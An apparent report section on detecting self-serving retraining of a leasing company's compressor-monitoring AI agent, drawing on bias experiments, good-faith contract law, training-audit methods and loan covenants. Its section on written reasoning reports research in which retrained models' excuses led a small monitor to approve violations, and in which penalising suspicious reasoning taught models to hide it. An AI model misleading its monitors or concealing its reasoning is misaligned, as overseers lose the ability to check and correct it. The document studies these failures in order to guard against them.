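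## Telling a self-serving update from an honest refinement

With no outcome to count, the plant needs other ways to tell whether the leasing company's update was self-serving.

Suppose the company opens up 400 compressors that vibrated briefly at start-up and finds damage in four, the same 1 percent as in machines that started smoothly. Its agent then stops reporting start-up vibrations. Now suppose the company instead retrains its agent to keep repair bills low, without gathering new evidence. By the definitions used here, the first change is an honest refinement and the second is a self-serving update. In both cases, the plant sees reports fall from thirty a month to twelve, and the company saves eighteen technician visits.

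Greater accuracy doesn't prove that an update was honest either. If twelve of the eighteen reports lost through the repair-bill training were false alarms and six were real faults, the agent now makes six fewer mistakes a month, although nobody trained it for accuracy. JPMorgan's old risk model was probably too cautious, but the bank also had a self-serving reason to replace it.

### Better predictions elsewhere

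A real discovery about compressors should hold for machines that this contract doesn't cover. The company may lease the same machines to other customers under contracts that make it pay for breakdowns. If start-up vibrations are harmless, an agent that ignores them will catch just as many breakdowns on those machines, with fewer false alarms. The agent trained on repair bills would probably miss faults, and the company would have to pay for the resulting breakdowns.

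But a model can improve in general and still favour the company in the cases that matter to the plant. Suppose the model ranks vibrations by danger, and a threshold decides which count as "material". Retraining can improve the ranking while raising the threshold. Similarly, the German banks' approved models were better at separating good borrowers from bad ones but underestimated the chance of default.

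An honest refinement can also fail this test. If the plant compresses a corrosive gas that no other customer uses, what the company learns about the plant's machines may not help it predict how other customers' machines behave.

### The same word in the company's favour

Suppose the contract also lets the company bill the plant when careless operation causes a "material anomaly". After the start-up study, the agent should stop both reporting start-up vibrations and billing for them. If it keeps billing for vibrations it no longer reports, it is using one meaning of the term for the company's rights and another for its duties.

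Psychologists have found that people judge fairness in their own favor. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe an experiment in which participants imagined that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten hours. Participants who imagined working the ten hours themselves thought they deserved $35.24 on average. When the other person had worked the ten hours, participants thought $30.29 was fair.

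However, a self-serving agent can afford to be consistent if the new reading saves it more money than it loses. If the company sends the plant four such bills a year, it can give them all up and still be much better off by avoiding 216 visits. An honest agent may also have good reason to be inconsistent, because the same word can serve different purposes in different clauses. A reporting duty exists to give early warning, so a low threshold makes sense, but a clause that makes the plant pay for damage arguably needs a higher one.

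### An offer to share the gain

The company could also show good faith by adjusting the price so that both parties keep their original shares of the gain. According to *Peter Gerhart on Good Faith* (2021), the legal scholar derived the whole duty of good faith from a principle of preserving the balance the parties first struck.

In the earlier worked example, the company ended with $20,000 and the plant with $10,000. Suppose the start-up study cuts the company's monitoring costs from $30,000 to $21,000 and costs the plant nothing. The joint gain rises from $30,000 to $39,000. To keep the two-to-one division, the company would lower its price by $3,000, leaving it with $26,000 and the plant with $13,000. By contrast, the narrower reporting duty in the worked example saved the company $15,000 and cost the plant $30,000, so the company's savings couldn't have covered the plant's loss.

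An honest company may still refuse to share the savings, because a fixed price is partly a reward for finding cheaper ways to do the job, and the plant may have accepted that when it signed. But a company with a biased reading can make an offer that looks generous, since a plant that doesn't know it has lost $30,000 may be pleased with a $5,000 "share of the savings".

### Reversing the stakes

Another criterion, which follows from the definition of an honest refinement, is whether the company would have made the same update if each report had earned it money.

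Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, explains why this kind of comparison works even when nobody knows the right answer. A case has only one true probability of being won, so if people randomly assigned to opposite sides make systematically different predictions, at least one side must be wrong. Spamann had 391 law students argue a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading, in groups with a lawyer for each side and a justice. More than half of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's lawyers, and the justices fell in between. Most students had received their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier.

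The company could make the same comparison by training two copies of its agent from the same starting point. One copy would work for a company that pays for visits, and the other for a company that earns a fee on each report. After the start-up study, both copies should ignore start-up vibrations. Without new evidence, they would presumably come to interpret the agreed terms differently.

Taken strictly, though, this criterion would make the start-up study count as self-serving. The company opened up those 400 machines because visits were expensive. If reports had earned it money, it would have had no reason to look for harmless ones and would never have made the update, even though the finding is true. A fairer test seems to be whether a company with the opposite interest would have drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence.

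But that version of the question is too lenient towards a company that chooses its evidence. In an earlier example, the company ordered a test that detected only 36 percent of defects. People on either side would have been right to think a defect less likely after seeing the negative result. So we must also ask whether a company that earned a fee on each report would have accepted the test. It would have objected to one this weak, but it could hardly have objected to opening up 400 machines.

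### Sincere and still biased

Asking the company whether it would have done the same with the stakes reversed is unlikely to help, because people can be biased without knowing it. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues studied this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other the driver. Pairs that couldn't settle within half an hour had to accept the award of a real judge who had read the same file. Before bargaining, each student predicted the judge's award, with a small bonus for coming close. Babcock and colleagues report that, in experiments with this case, plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice as high as defendants'.

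In the 1995 experiment, students who learned their roles before reading the file made predictions that favoured their own side, and 72 percent of pairs settled. When students learned their roles only after reading it, the difference in predictions disappeared and 94 percent settled. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) explains that the researchers had expected this because it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate one has already made.

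The size of this effect is uncertain. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles first, but the effect was much smaller. One of its statistical analyses favoured no effect, though Hippel and Hoeppner consider the replication a success overall. The paper also found that how people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole drop in settlements.

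Experience doesn't seem to remove the bias. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reviews evidence from real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems that the rules didn't clearly settle. Auditors approved a firm's accounts 29 percent of the time when they imagined working for the firm, and 21 percent when they imagined working for an outside investor.

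In further experiments, Moore and colleagues had people advise the buyer or seller of a company. The advisers gave a public valuation and then a private one, and they earned extra money if the private one was close to an expert panel's figure. The private valuations were biased too, which suggests that the advisers believed them. A leasing company that defends its new reading with conviction may also be sincere, but its sincerity gives the plant very little evidence that the reading is free of self-serving bias.

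Bias can persist even after the reason for it is gone. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) asked 149 students to sketch arguments for the prosecution or the defence in a theft case. Once their role was over, the students guessed what real judges had decided and were paid €5 if they were right. Former prosecutors were still 14 percentage points more likely than former defenders to predict a conviction. Engel and Glöckner attribute this to people building a coherent story and then playing down the evidence against it, which makes the story hard to dislodge.

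A test that reverses the stakes therefore has to do so while the agent is learning. If the company trained its agent to save on repairs and only then offered it a fee for each report, the agent might give the same answers as before, as the former prosecutors did, and a biased update would then pass the test. All of these experiments were on people, but Howe and Carroll found that language models' excuses followed whatever behaviour their training had rewarded, which gives some reason to expect the same of AI agents.

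Warnings do little to reduce the bias. Spamann reminded some students to answer as a "neutral, sober observer", with no detectable effect. Babcock and colleagues had found earlier that people who learned about the bias expected it in their opponents but thought themselves immune. Making people list the weaknesses in their own case did help. Among 49 pairs of business students, this cut the average gap between the two sides' predictions from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35 to 4 percent. The company's promise to review its updates impartially therefore offers little protection. Making it write out the best case for the old reading might help more, though the experiment doesn't show whether this would work on a retrained model.

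### Good faith in contract law

Courts have long had to distinguish acceptable conduct from underhanded dealing. American law requires each party to a contract to act in good faith, but scholars disagree about what that means.

Steven Burton's account of good faith, as Feinman describes it in *Good Faith and Reasonable Expectations*, starts from what a party gives up by signing. The leasing company gave up the chance to use its technicians elsewhere whenever a material anomaly occurs, so it acts in bad faith if it tries to take that chance back.

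Robert Summers thought that good faith had no general meaning and only ruled out many kinds of bad faith. Critics, including Burton, found this too vague to guide anyone. Summers (2009), in *Good Faith Revisited*, replied that courts give reasons when they rule out conduct, and people can apply those reasons to similar cases. In one of his examples, a client promises to pay whatever the client's own "sole judgment" finds reasonable, then refuses to name any sum. A court will set the sum instead, and the client's duty is to exercise reasonable judgment. The leasing company is in a similar position, because it uses its own model to decide what is material.

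It is hard to assign a motive to a trained model, so the plant needs to know whether either account depends on one. Burton's idea of an attempt to take something back suggests a purpose. A court could ignore purpose and ask only whether the company has recovered what it gave up, judged by what a reasonable plant would have expected. But the start-up study also frees technicians for other work, so to clear it under this test, a court would have to find that the company never promised visits for harmless vibrations. The parties may disagree about that.

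Summers's approach is easier to apply without identifying a motive. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, adopted his analysis and excludes from good faith any conduct that violates "community standards of decency, fairness or reasonableness". The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute used across the United States, once defined good faith mainly as honesty but now also requires reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. An agent could be honest in believing its new reading and still not meet those standards. *The concept of good faith*, a chapter on European private law, similarly distinguishes good faith as a state of mind from objective good faith, which is the kind that general good-faith clauses refer to.

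Judges don't always distinguish the two. In *Brunswick Hills* (2005), a landlord and its lawyer evaded a tenant's inquiries, and the tenant missed a payment required to exercise an option. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled for the tenant and called proof of bad motive "vital". Yet it also quoted a rule that evasions breach the duty of good faith even if the party "believes his conduct to be justified". Feinman calls the opinion incoherent because the definitions it cites include standards that a party can break unintentionally. If a court required a bad motive, the plant would have to find one among the company's engineers, and there might not be one after the repair-bill training.

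Other courts enforce the duty of good faith only when a party has also broken an express term. For this reason, a federal court rejected a Burger King franchisee's claim that the company had acted in bad faith by allowing a competing restaurant nearby. The plant has a stronger case because it can at least point to an express promise to report every "material anomaly".

### A partner who insists on the old reading

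The plant can also abuse an outdated reading. In a 1996 article on hold-ups, excerpted in Bolton's *Covenant of Good Faith & The Economics of Contracts* (2019), Benjamin Klein argued that written terms are never perfect, so a party can hold up its partner by enforcing them rigidly, even against what both intended. The argument doesn't depend on the history behind his example, which was again the disputed Fisher Body case. He says Fisher hired workers instead of buying machines because the price formula added a markup to their wages.

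After the start-up study, the plant could insist on the old reading and demand all thirty visits. Eighteen of them are worth nothing to the plant but would cost the company $9,000 over the life of the contract. If the company has already installed its compressors and sensors, it can't leave cheaply, so the plant could ask for nearly $9,000 to accept the new reading. This would also be a hold-up, with the company as the victim.

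Klein assumes that courts have little discretion over unambiguous terms, so the more the parties write down, the more likely a court is to help one of them carry out a hold-up of this kind. A judge can consider new evidence when deciding what "material" means, but not when the contract specifies "thirty visits a month". The vagueness of "material" exposes the plant to a convenient retraining, but it also protects the company from a rigid partner.

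Cohen (1998), in *Implied Terms and Interpretation in Contract Law*, concludes that whether economic theory favors keeping to the literal text or looking beyond it depends on the cost of drafting, the risk that the court will make a mistake, and the risk of opportunism. Gergen, in *A Defense of Judicial Reconstruction of Contracts*, lists several doctrines, including mistake and good faith, that let courts excuse or modify terms even between sophisticated parties. The usual objection is that such parties should be able to design their contracts better than a court can.

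One of Cohen's examples shows that imagining the stakes reversed can also expose this kind of opportunism. A buyer rejects goods for arriving late, after the market price has fallen below the contract price. If the buyer would have accepted the same late goods had the price risen, the delay is probably a pretext. The same test for the plant is whether it would still want the eighteen visits if it had to pay for them.

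### What reversed stakes leave undecided

Reversing the stakes is the best of the four criteria because it is the only one that tests what caused the update. The other three (better predictions elsewhere, consistent use of a word and an offer to share) are useful clues, but a self-serving update can meet all of them.

Most real updates will probably be partly honest and partly self-serving. Suppose new evidence clears eight of the thirty monthly alarms, but the company's agent drops eighteen and reports twelve. A copy trained with the stakes reversed drops only the eight and reports twenty-two. The gap of ten reports shows that the stakes influenced at least one copy, but not which one, because a difference between two sides could come entirely from one of them, as Spamann notes. The copy that earns a fee on each report may be reporting too many alarms. A third copy with no stake in the number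 of reports, like the students who played justices, would help to locate the bias. It could still be wrong for reasons unrelated to money, for example because engineers find alarms annoying.

The criterion also doesn't settle who should bear the cost of an honest refinement. If the 400 machines had shown that start-up vibrations were more dangerous than anyone thought, an honest agent might have raised its reports from thirty to fifty a month. The company would then owe twenty more visits a month for the same fee. Even if the update would have been made whichever side it favored, the company could fairly say that it never agreed to do so much work at that price.

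## What a counterparty can check

Only the leasing company can train copies of its agent with the stakes reversed. The plant can check only what the company lets it see, which may be just the agent's answers or may also include past updates, training records or the agent's written reasoning.

### Answers alone

The plant can compare the old and new models on reference cases, a fixed set of situations whose classifications the parties agreed on when they signed. It doesn't need the old model if it saved that model's answers. It ignores the cases where both models give the same answer and counts how many of the others changed in each direction.

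Suppose twelve cases changed, and ten of the changes favour the company. If each change were equally likely to favour either side, the probability of ten or more would be

(66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 79 / 4,096 ≈ 1.9 percent

because exactly ten of twelve changes can favour the company in 66 ways, eleven in 12 ways and all twelve in one. JPMorgan's one-sided valuations looked suspicious for the same reason, and its reviewers skipped a similar comparison when they let the new risk model into use.

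The plant needs to choose borderline cases from both sides of the old threshold. The company's agent dropped eighteen reports out of 1,000 sensor readings a month, so a random hundred readings would include only about two changes. Using only past reports would bias the result, because a case that the old model reported can only stay the same or change in the company's favour.

Related cases weaken the test. Suppose the twelve cases are four vibration patterns, each recorded on three compressors. A model that reclassifies a pattern will probably do so on all three machines, so the plant has closer to four independent changes than twelve. All four would favour the company by chance one time in sixteen.

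A small set will also often miss a moderate bias. If each of an agent's changes has a 70 percent chance of favouring the company, ten or more out of twelve will favour it only about a quarter of the time. With fifty changed cases and a cutoff of 32, the plant would detect the same bias about 86 percent of the time, with a 3 percent risk of accusing an unbiased agent.

But the risk is 3 percent only if honest changes are equally likely to go either way, and new evidence can push them all in one direction. After the start-up study, every change that involves a start-up vibration should favour the company. Correcting an old model that was too cautious has a similar effect. If 80 percent of honest corrections favour the company, then 56 percent of honest updates with twelve changes will have ten or more in its favour.

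The plant can learn more from cases where it knows what happened to the machine. If technicians later opened the ten compressors and found them sound, the plant has little reason to complain, but if six had cracked bearings, the company owes it an explanation. These outcomes are a better guide than the agreed classifications, because the classifications record what the parties believed when they signed, and an honest discovery will contradict some of them.

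A company that knows the reference cases in advance can train its agent to handle them as before while changing how it handles everything else. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent this without exposing the model. The company first commits to its model by sending a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test cases only after receiving this fingerprint. The company then runs the committed model on them and supplies a zero-knowledge proof of the score, which lets the auditor verify the score without learning anything else about the weights.

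Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Those times cover only the model's main operations. The proof also uses a rounded copy of the weights, so the working model might give a different result in a case very near the threshold. The company could still use another model for its daily decisions, unless it also proved that the committed model had produced each answer.

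### A history of updates

If the agent also states how probable it thinks a defect is, the plant can track that probability from one update to the next. *Divisible Updating* notes that under Bayes' rule these probabilities form a martingale. They don't drift predictably, because the best forecast of tomorrow's probability is today's.

If the company paid in proportion to the probability of a defect, the amount it expected to owe couldn't drift predictably either. A plant that saw that amount fall at update after update for the same machines would have reason to doubt that evidence alone explained the falls.

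The plant should measure the size of the changes in the agent's estimate, not just count them. Suppose a compressor has a 10 percent chance of a hidden defect, and a defect has a 50 percent chance of showing up in any given month. There is a 95 percent chance that no defect shows up that month, and the agent should then lower its estimate to about 5 percent. The other 5 percent of the time, the estimate jumps to 100 percent. The average change is zero, but a plant that only counted rises and falls would see mostly falls and accuse an honest agent.

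Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derive a second test. A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule must on average become more certain as its beliefs move. For one update from a belief p to a new belief q,

E[(q − p)²] = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)]

where E means the average over everything the agent might learn. The left side is the expected movement. On the right, p(1 − p) measures uncertainty, which is greatest at one half and zero at certainty, so the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. The equation follows from the martingale property, because the average of q is p.

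This test can expose an agent whose estimate depends on which answer is convenient that month. If its belief goes from 0.6 to 0.3 and back twice, the average change is zero, so the drift test doesn't detect the problem. But the squared movements add up to 0.36, while the agent is no more certain than when it started. One such history might be bad luck, but the same pattern across many machines would be hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule.

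Neither test detects a biased choice of evidence. In the earlier example, the weak compressor test usually freed the company from its duty to report. But the agent passes both tests, because its average belief stayed the same and the expected movement and expected fall in uncertainty were both 0.044. The company gains only because its duty depends on which side of 0.5 the agent's belief falls.

The threshold can also make honest learning look suspicious. An agent with a belief of 0.6 must report. After a perfect inspection, it must report only 60 percent of the time, so the expected number of reports falls even though nobody has done anything wrong. The plant should therefore apply these tests to the agent's probabilities rather than its reports, and ask separately which inspections the company ordered and which it turned down.

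An agent can also fail the tests without being self-serving. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. *Divisible Updating* describes a class of rules that produce such over- or underreaction and still lead to the truth in the end. Training a neural network doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly either, so a counterparty should treat a failure as a reason to check the direction of the errors.

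The tests also need a long history. If the company reverses half of the updates that would have increased its reports, the count falls by an average of 0.8 reports per update, as calculated earlier. Because the random changes have a standard deviation of four, the plant would need around a hundred updates to clearly distinguish this fall from chance. A count of thirty reports a month, falling by 0.8 per update, would reach zero well before then.

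### Records of training

The plant can look for the cause of an update more directly if the company keeps records of how it trained the model. Training consists of many small steps, each calculated from a batch of examples. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a scheme in which the trainer saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and lists the batches and settings used between them. A verifier recomputes some of the steps and checks that each result is close to the next checkpoint, allowing a small difference because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

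Jia and colleagues wanted to expose a thief who claims to have trained a stolen model, or a hired worker who returns results without doing the computation. They argue that faking a training log would take at least as much work as training the model. But the leasing company did train its model, and the plant wants to know what data the company used, which this argument doesn't address.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, take up this question. The trainer gives the verifier its data, code and checkpoints. The verifier then relies on the fact that a language model briefly does unusually well on text it has just learned from. For an example d and a checkpoint W, it calculates

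memorisation(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

where loss measures how badly the model predicts an example. Memorisation should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. If it doesn't, the trainer probably didn't use the data it declared. Checking 1 percent of the data this way costs about 1.3 percent of the computing used for training.

In experiments with small language models, these tests exposed records that joined two separate runs or listed data the trainer had skipped. They can't detect undeclared extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. Recomputing the affected steps would reveal the extra data, but a modest amount added in a few places would probably go undetected. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning (training on rewards), which the company used to retrain its agent to keep repair bills low.

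A company can also try to falsify the list of training data without changing the model. This can work because each training step depends on an average over a batch of examples, and two large batches can have almost the same average without sharing a single example. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) took steps that had used a particular example and searched for batches without it that would move the model to nearly the same place. On a small model that recognises handwritten digits, batches of 1,000 left a difference of about 0.000001 between the resulting weights. They also proved that, with large enough batches and unlimited fresh data, such forgeries exist for any tolerance above zero. The company could therefore train on biased repair records, replace them in the log and deny having used them.

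In practice these forgeries are easier to catch than the theorem suggests. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much results vary because of hardware alone and found that forged steps were often off by several orders of magnitude more. A verifier who sets the tolerance at the level of hardware noise would reject those forgeries. Choi and colleagues block forgery by deriving the order of the training examples from a fingerprint of the whole dataset, so changing even one example afterwards would imply a completely different order.

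Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) remove the tolerance in *OPEN-1B*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights using software that fixes the order of every calculation, so any step gives exactly the same result on different makes of chip. No ordinary machine could replay the whole run alone, so they invite many people to check a few steps each. But they published their data and regular checkpoints, which the leasing company would presumably refuse to do.

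Several systems from 2025 and 2026 require less disclosure. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, a 2026 paper on auditing proprietary models, the client receives fingerprints of the model's internal states during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and later picks layers and steps for the provider to rerun inside secure hardware. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves in zero knowledge that every step of a fine-tuning run was correct, for models with up to 13 billion weights. This is possible partly because the method trains only a small set of added weights. Liang and colleagues consider such proofs impractical for the full training of a large language model.

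*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a combination of methods that takes less computation. The software adds a signed entry to a permanent record at every training step and replays a random selection of steps. A verifier can then ask whether the trainer used a given example or left it out. For a model with 2 billion weights, this made training at most 19 percent slower. The practical version depends on a hidden program on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't copy or alter that program.

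Random replay catches widespread cheating much more reliably than a single false step. If a verifier replays each step with probability c, a company that falsifies k steps escapes detection with probability (1 − c)^k. When c is 5 percent, a company that falsifies sixty steps escapes less than 5 percent of the time, but one that falsifies a single step escapes 95 percent of the time. *ReplayAudit* (2026) planted two false reports and a skipped update in a 100-step fine-tuning run. The random audit never reached the skipped update, but a check aimed at that step caught it.

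### The candidates that the company discards

Suppose the company trains ten models, keeps a perfect record of each, and adopts the one under which it owes least. It gives the plant only that model's record. The plant would find every step correct and every example genuine, but would learn nothing about the other nine models. In the earlier calculation, choosing among ten independent candidates reduced what the company owed by about six reports a month.

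The scheme of Choi and colleagues openly allows this. The training order depends on the data and on a random number that the trainer picks. They included the number so that trainers could run several experiments. It has 32 bits, so the company can choose from more than four billion values. The scheme is meant to establish what data went into a given model, and the freedom to choose the number is not a flaw for that purpose.

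It would help if the company had to enter each run in a shared record before starting it. The plant would then see ten candidates and could account for the company having chosen among them. But the company could experiment off the record, then repeat the run it liked best and record only the repeat. Such experiments can take very little computing time. The fine-tuning run in *ReplayAudit* used a model with 7 billion weights and took about six minutes on one graphics card.

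The plant can make secret rehearsals less useful by supplying the random number. The company first commits to its data, code and settings. The plant then sends a number it has kept secret, which the company has to use. The company can no longer know in advance which model it will get, although it can still try different datasets and settings before it commits. If these choices and the random number each account for half of the variance in what the company owes, its best saving from ten tries falls from about six reports a month to about four.

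The parties can also agree in advance on a rule for choosing among candidate models. If the company commits to adopting whichever model catches the most faults on a named set of past breakdowns, it can train as many as it likes without selecting for a smaller bill. The company may still have picked that set with the bill in mind, so the plant should help choose it.

A counterparty can also check whether the training data was chosen selectively. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system in which a company commits to its dataset and model, proves that the model was trained on the dataset, and later answers an auditor's questions about them without revealing either. The plant could ask what share of the inspection records came from compressors that the old agent had not reported. If the share were close to zero, the new agent would have had little chance to learn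 about the faults that the old one missed.

Training records also don't cover changes to the agent's prompt. The company can change how its agent classifies vibrations by rewording that prompt, and the plant would need a separate record of the agent's instructions to notice.

### The agent's written reasoning

The agent may also write out its reasoning before it decides whether a vibration is material. Reading this reasoning may not help the plant, because similar reasoning misled a monitor in Howe and Carroll's experiments. They asked the original Llama 3 8B, a small model, to judge whether retrained versions of it were following the spirit of their principles. The monitor sometimes correctly flagged a violation when it saw only the principles and the final answer, but approved the same answer once it had also read the reasoning. Such cases became more common during training in all five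 settings.

The reasoning fooled a stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in only 0 to 2 of about 60 cases, however long the model had trained. Howe and Carroll warn that AI companies usually rely on small monitors because running strong ones on everything costs too much. Sending doubtful cases to a stronger monitor may not solve this, because a small monitor that accepts the excuse won't flag the case as doubtful.

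The plant has far fewer cases to review, with eighteen missing reports a month, so it could use a strong monitor and ask for a verdict both before and after the monitor reads the agent's reasoning. A person could review any case where the monitor's verdict changed from violation to approval after it read the reasoning. This might not work against a more capable agent, since Howe and Carroll doubt that a monitor can reliably judge a model as capable as itself. The company also shouldn't train its agent to satisfy the monitor, because earlier research that Howe and Carroll cite found that penalising suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide it.

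If the dispute goes to court, the plant's lawyers may want the agent's reasoning as evidence. Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, divides such evidence into provenance records and fidelity records. A provenance record contains the agent's instructions, its authority, the tools it used and the commitments it made, with times and signatures. Hoffman thinks the industry has nearly solved how to keep one. A fidelity record would explain why the agent actually acted as it did, and Hoffman doubts that one exists for most current models. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when planted hints changed the answers of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model mentioned the hints only about a quarter of the time.

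Asking the agent afterwards is no better, because a language model writes a new explanation each time someone asks. Even if its explanations have always matched its reasoning, the agent might be sincerely describing reasoning that was biased.

Some legal scholars think none of this matters, because contract law looks at what a party's words and conduct would mean to a reasonable person. Hoffman only partly agrees. When a term is truly ambiguous, courts sometimes ask what the parties understood by it, and the duty of good faith can depend on whether a party was honest. Otherwise, a judge can look to trade customs and the parties' past dealings. The plant can point to six months of reports, at thirty a month, but two agents that closed a single deal overnight would have no such history.

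If someone has kept the old model, the plant may have better evidence than the agent's explanations. An expert could run the old model on the disputed vibrations many times and count how often it reports them. The count would show how the agent used to apply the term, without relying on either model's explanations.

But the contract might keep such evidence out of court. Hoffman drafts a clause that bars the parties from using prompts, logs, written reasoning or the inner workings of a model to interpret their agreement. It makes exceptions for fraud, for disputes about an agent's authority and for a party that deliberately made its agent conceal a record. These exceptions probably would not cover a company whose agent drifted during ordinary training. A plant that signs this clause could lose its best evidence of how the agent used to read "material", so it should ask for an additional exception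 covering updates.

The table compares the checks.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new answers on reference cases | A one-sided change in how the agent classifies situations | The cause of the change, and moderate bias when few cases change | Little, if the plant saved the old answers and has enough borderline cases |
| Probabilities over many updates | Steady drift, or swings that bring no greater certainty | A biased choice of tests when a duty has a threshold | Years of records, unless updates are frequent |
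| Training records | False claims about the data or the training steps | Discarded candidates, reworded prompts and small changes in steps that nobody replays | From about 1 percent of the training compute to 40 percent of the training time, and often disclosure of private data |
| A random number from the plant, sent after the company commits | Picking the cheapest of many random variants | A search through datasets and settings before the commitment | Little computing, but the company must accept a model it hasn't seen |
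| Written reasoning | Excuses that a strong monitor recognises | Motives that the agent didn't write down, and excuses that persuade the monitor | A strong monitor and some human review |

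## Agreeing in advance which version of a model or standard governs

The plant would have less to detect if the contract named a governing version, the version of the agent's model that fixes the meaning of "material anomaly." The leasing company could then retrain its agent without changing what it owes. Lenders and borrowers have written terms like this for decades, because loan contracts rely on accounting standards that change while the loan is outstanding.

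### Three rules from loan contracts

A business loan usually includes covenants, which are limits the borrower must respect, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. A breach gives the lender more control over the borrower, and a lender that waives the breach may want something in return. American borrowers calculate these figures under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets GAAP, issued nearly 17 updates a year between 2009 and 2018. In the notation used earlier, the covenant is w, the borrower's finances are s and the accounting standard is M.

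A change in M alone can put a borrower in breach. One recent standard made companies record ordinary leases on their balance sheets, so a retailer that rents its shops could exceed a debt limit without borrowing more. *The Treatment of Accounting Changes in Covenants and Debt Contracting Efficiency* (Zhu, 2020) describes the case of ARTISTdirect, which missed some of its covenants at the end of 2005 because accounting rules counted its warrants (rights to buy its shares) as a current liability. In April 2006, its lenders waived the breach and agreed to leave the warrants out of future calculations.

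A frozen rule applies the standard in force at signing until the loan ends, while a floating rule always applies the current standard. A frozen-on-request rule applies the current standard unless either side asks for a freeze, as in a 2016 loan to Abbott Laboratories. If Abbott or its lenders objected to a change in the standard, the two sides had to negotiate in good faith to preserve the covenant's original intent. The old standard applied until they agreed, and Abbott had to show its figures under both standards.

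The table applies the rules to the self-serving update in the worked example and to the start-up study described earlier, which saved the company $9,000 and cost the plant nothing. Amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars.

| Rule | Self-serving update: plant / company | Start-up study: plant / company |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 10 / 20 | 10 / 20 |
| Floating | −28 / 41 | 10 / 29 |
| Frozen on request | 10 / 20 | 10 / 29 |

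The last row assumes that the plant hears about every update and objects only to those that hurt it.

If the parties can choose only between frozen and floating, the better choice depends on how often updates are self-serving. Let q be the chance that the next one is. A floating rule gives an expected joint gain of

13q + 39(1 − q) = 39 − 26q

compared with 30 under a frozen rule, so floating is better only if q is below 9/26, or about 35 percent. But q isn't fixed. Under a floating rule, the company earns 41 from the self-serving update and 29 from the honest one, so it has a reason to make q larger.

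The accounting board has no such reason, because it isn't a party to the loan. A floating rule is therefore much safer for a lender than for the plant. For a lender, the closest equivalent to the plant's problem is a voluntary accounting change, in which the borrower switches from one permitted method to another.

### What freezing is worth to lenders

Beatty, Ramesh and Weber (2002), in *The importance of accounting changes in debt contracts*, compared interest rates on loans whose covenant tests included accounting changes with rates on loans whose tests excluded them. They controlled for other influences on the rate and for borrowers not being assigned their terms at random. Rates were 0.84 percentage points lower when the contract excluded voluntary changes, which is $84,000 a year on a $10 million loan.

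This looks like a price for the freedom to reinterpret. Beatty and colleagues conclude that borrowers pay it partly for flexibility that may help them avoid breaches and partly to avoid keeping duplicate records. The record-keeping motive could be large, because excluding mandatory changes lowered the rate by 71 basis points, almost as much, even though borrowers don't decide when those changes happen. The 84 basis points therefore probably overstate what lenders charge for the risk of opportunism alone.

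Christensen and Nikolaev (2017), in *Contracting on GAAP Changes*, classified 16,655 credit agreements of listed American companies and found that between 1994 and 2012 the agreements became markedly more likely to exclude later changes in accounting rules. They link part of this trend to a shift in standard setters' aims, including closer alignment with international rules. Borrowers facing more uncertainty were more likely to include changes, possibly because a later standard can cover kinds of business that nobody foresaw at signing. Many lenders and borrowers therefore declined to be bound by the revisions of a body that had no stake in their loan. The plant has a stronger reason to decline, since its partner writes the revisions.

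Most earlier studies counted frozen-on-request terms as frozen, which hid a large shift in practice. In the 18,923 contracts that Zhu collected, the share with frozen-on-request terms rose from 7.4 percent in 1996 to 66.5 percent in 2017. Bargaining power seems to affect who gets them, because prominent lenders used them more often and larger borrowers were more likely to have floating terms. A plant with few alternative suppliers may not be able to insist on frozen-on-request terms.

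### Does frozen on request work?

The published version of this research, *Treatment of Accounting Changes and Covenant Violation Errors* (Zhu, 2024), reports that frozen-on-request terms reduce both false violations, in which a sound borrower breaches a covenant, and missed violations, in which a borrower gets into trouble without breaching one.

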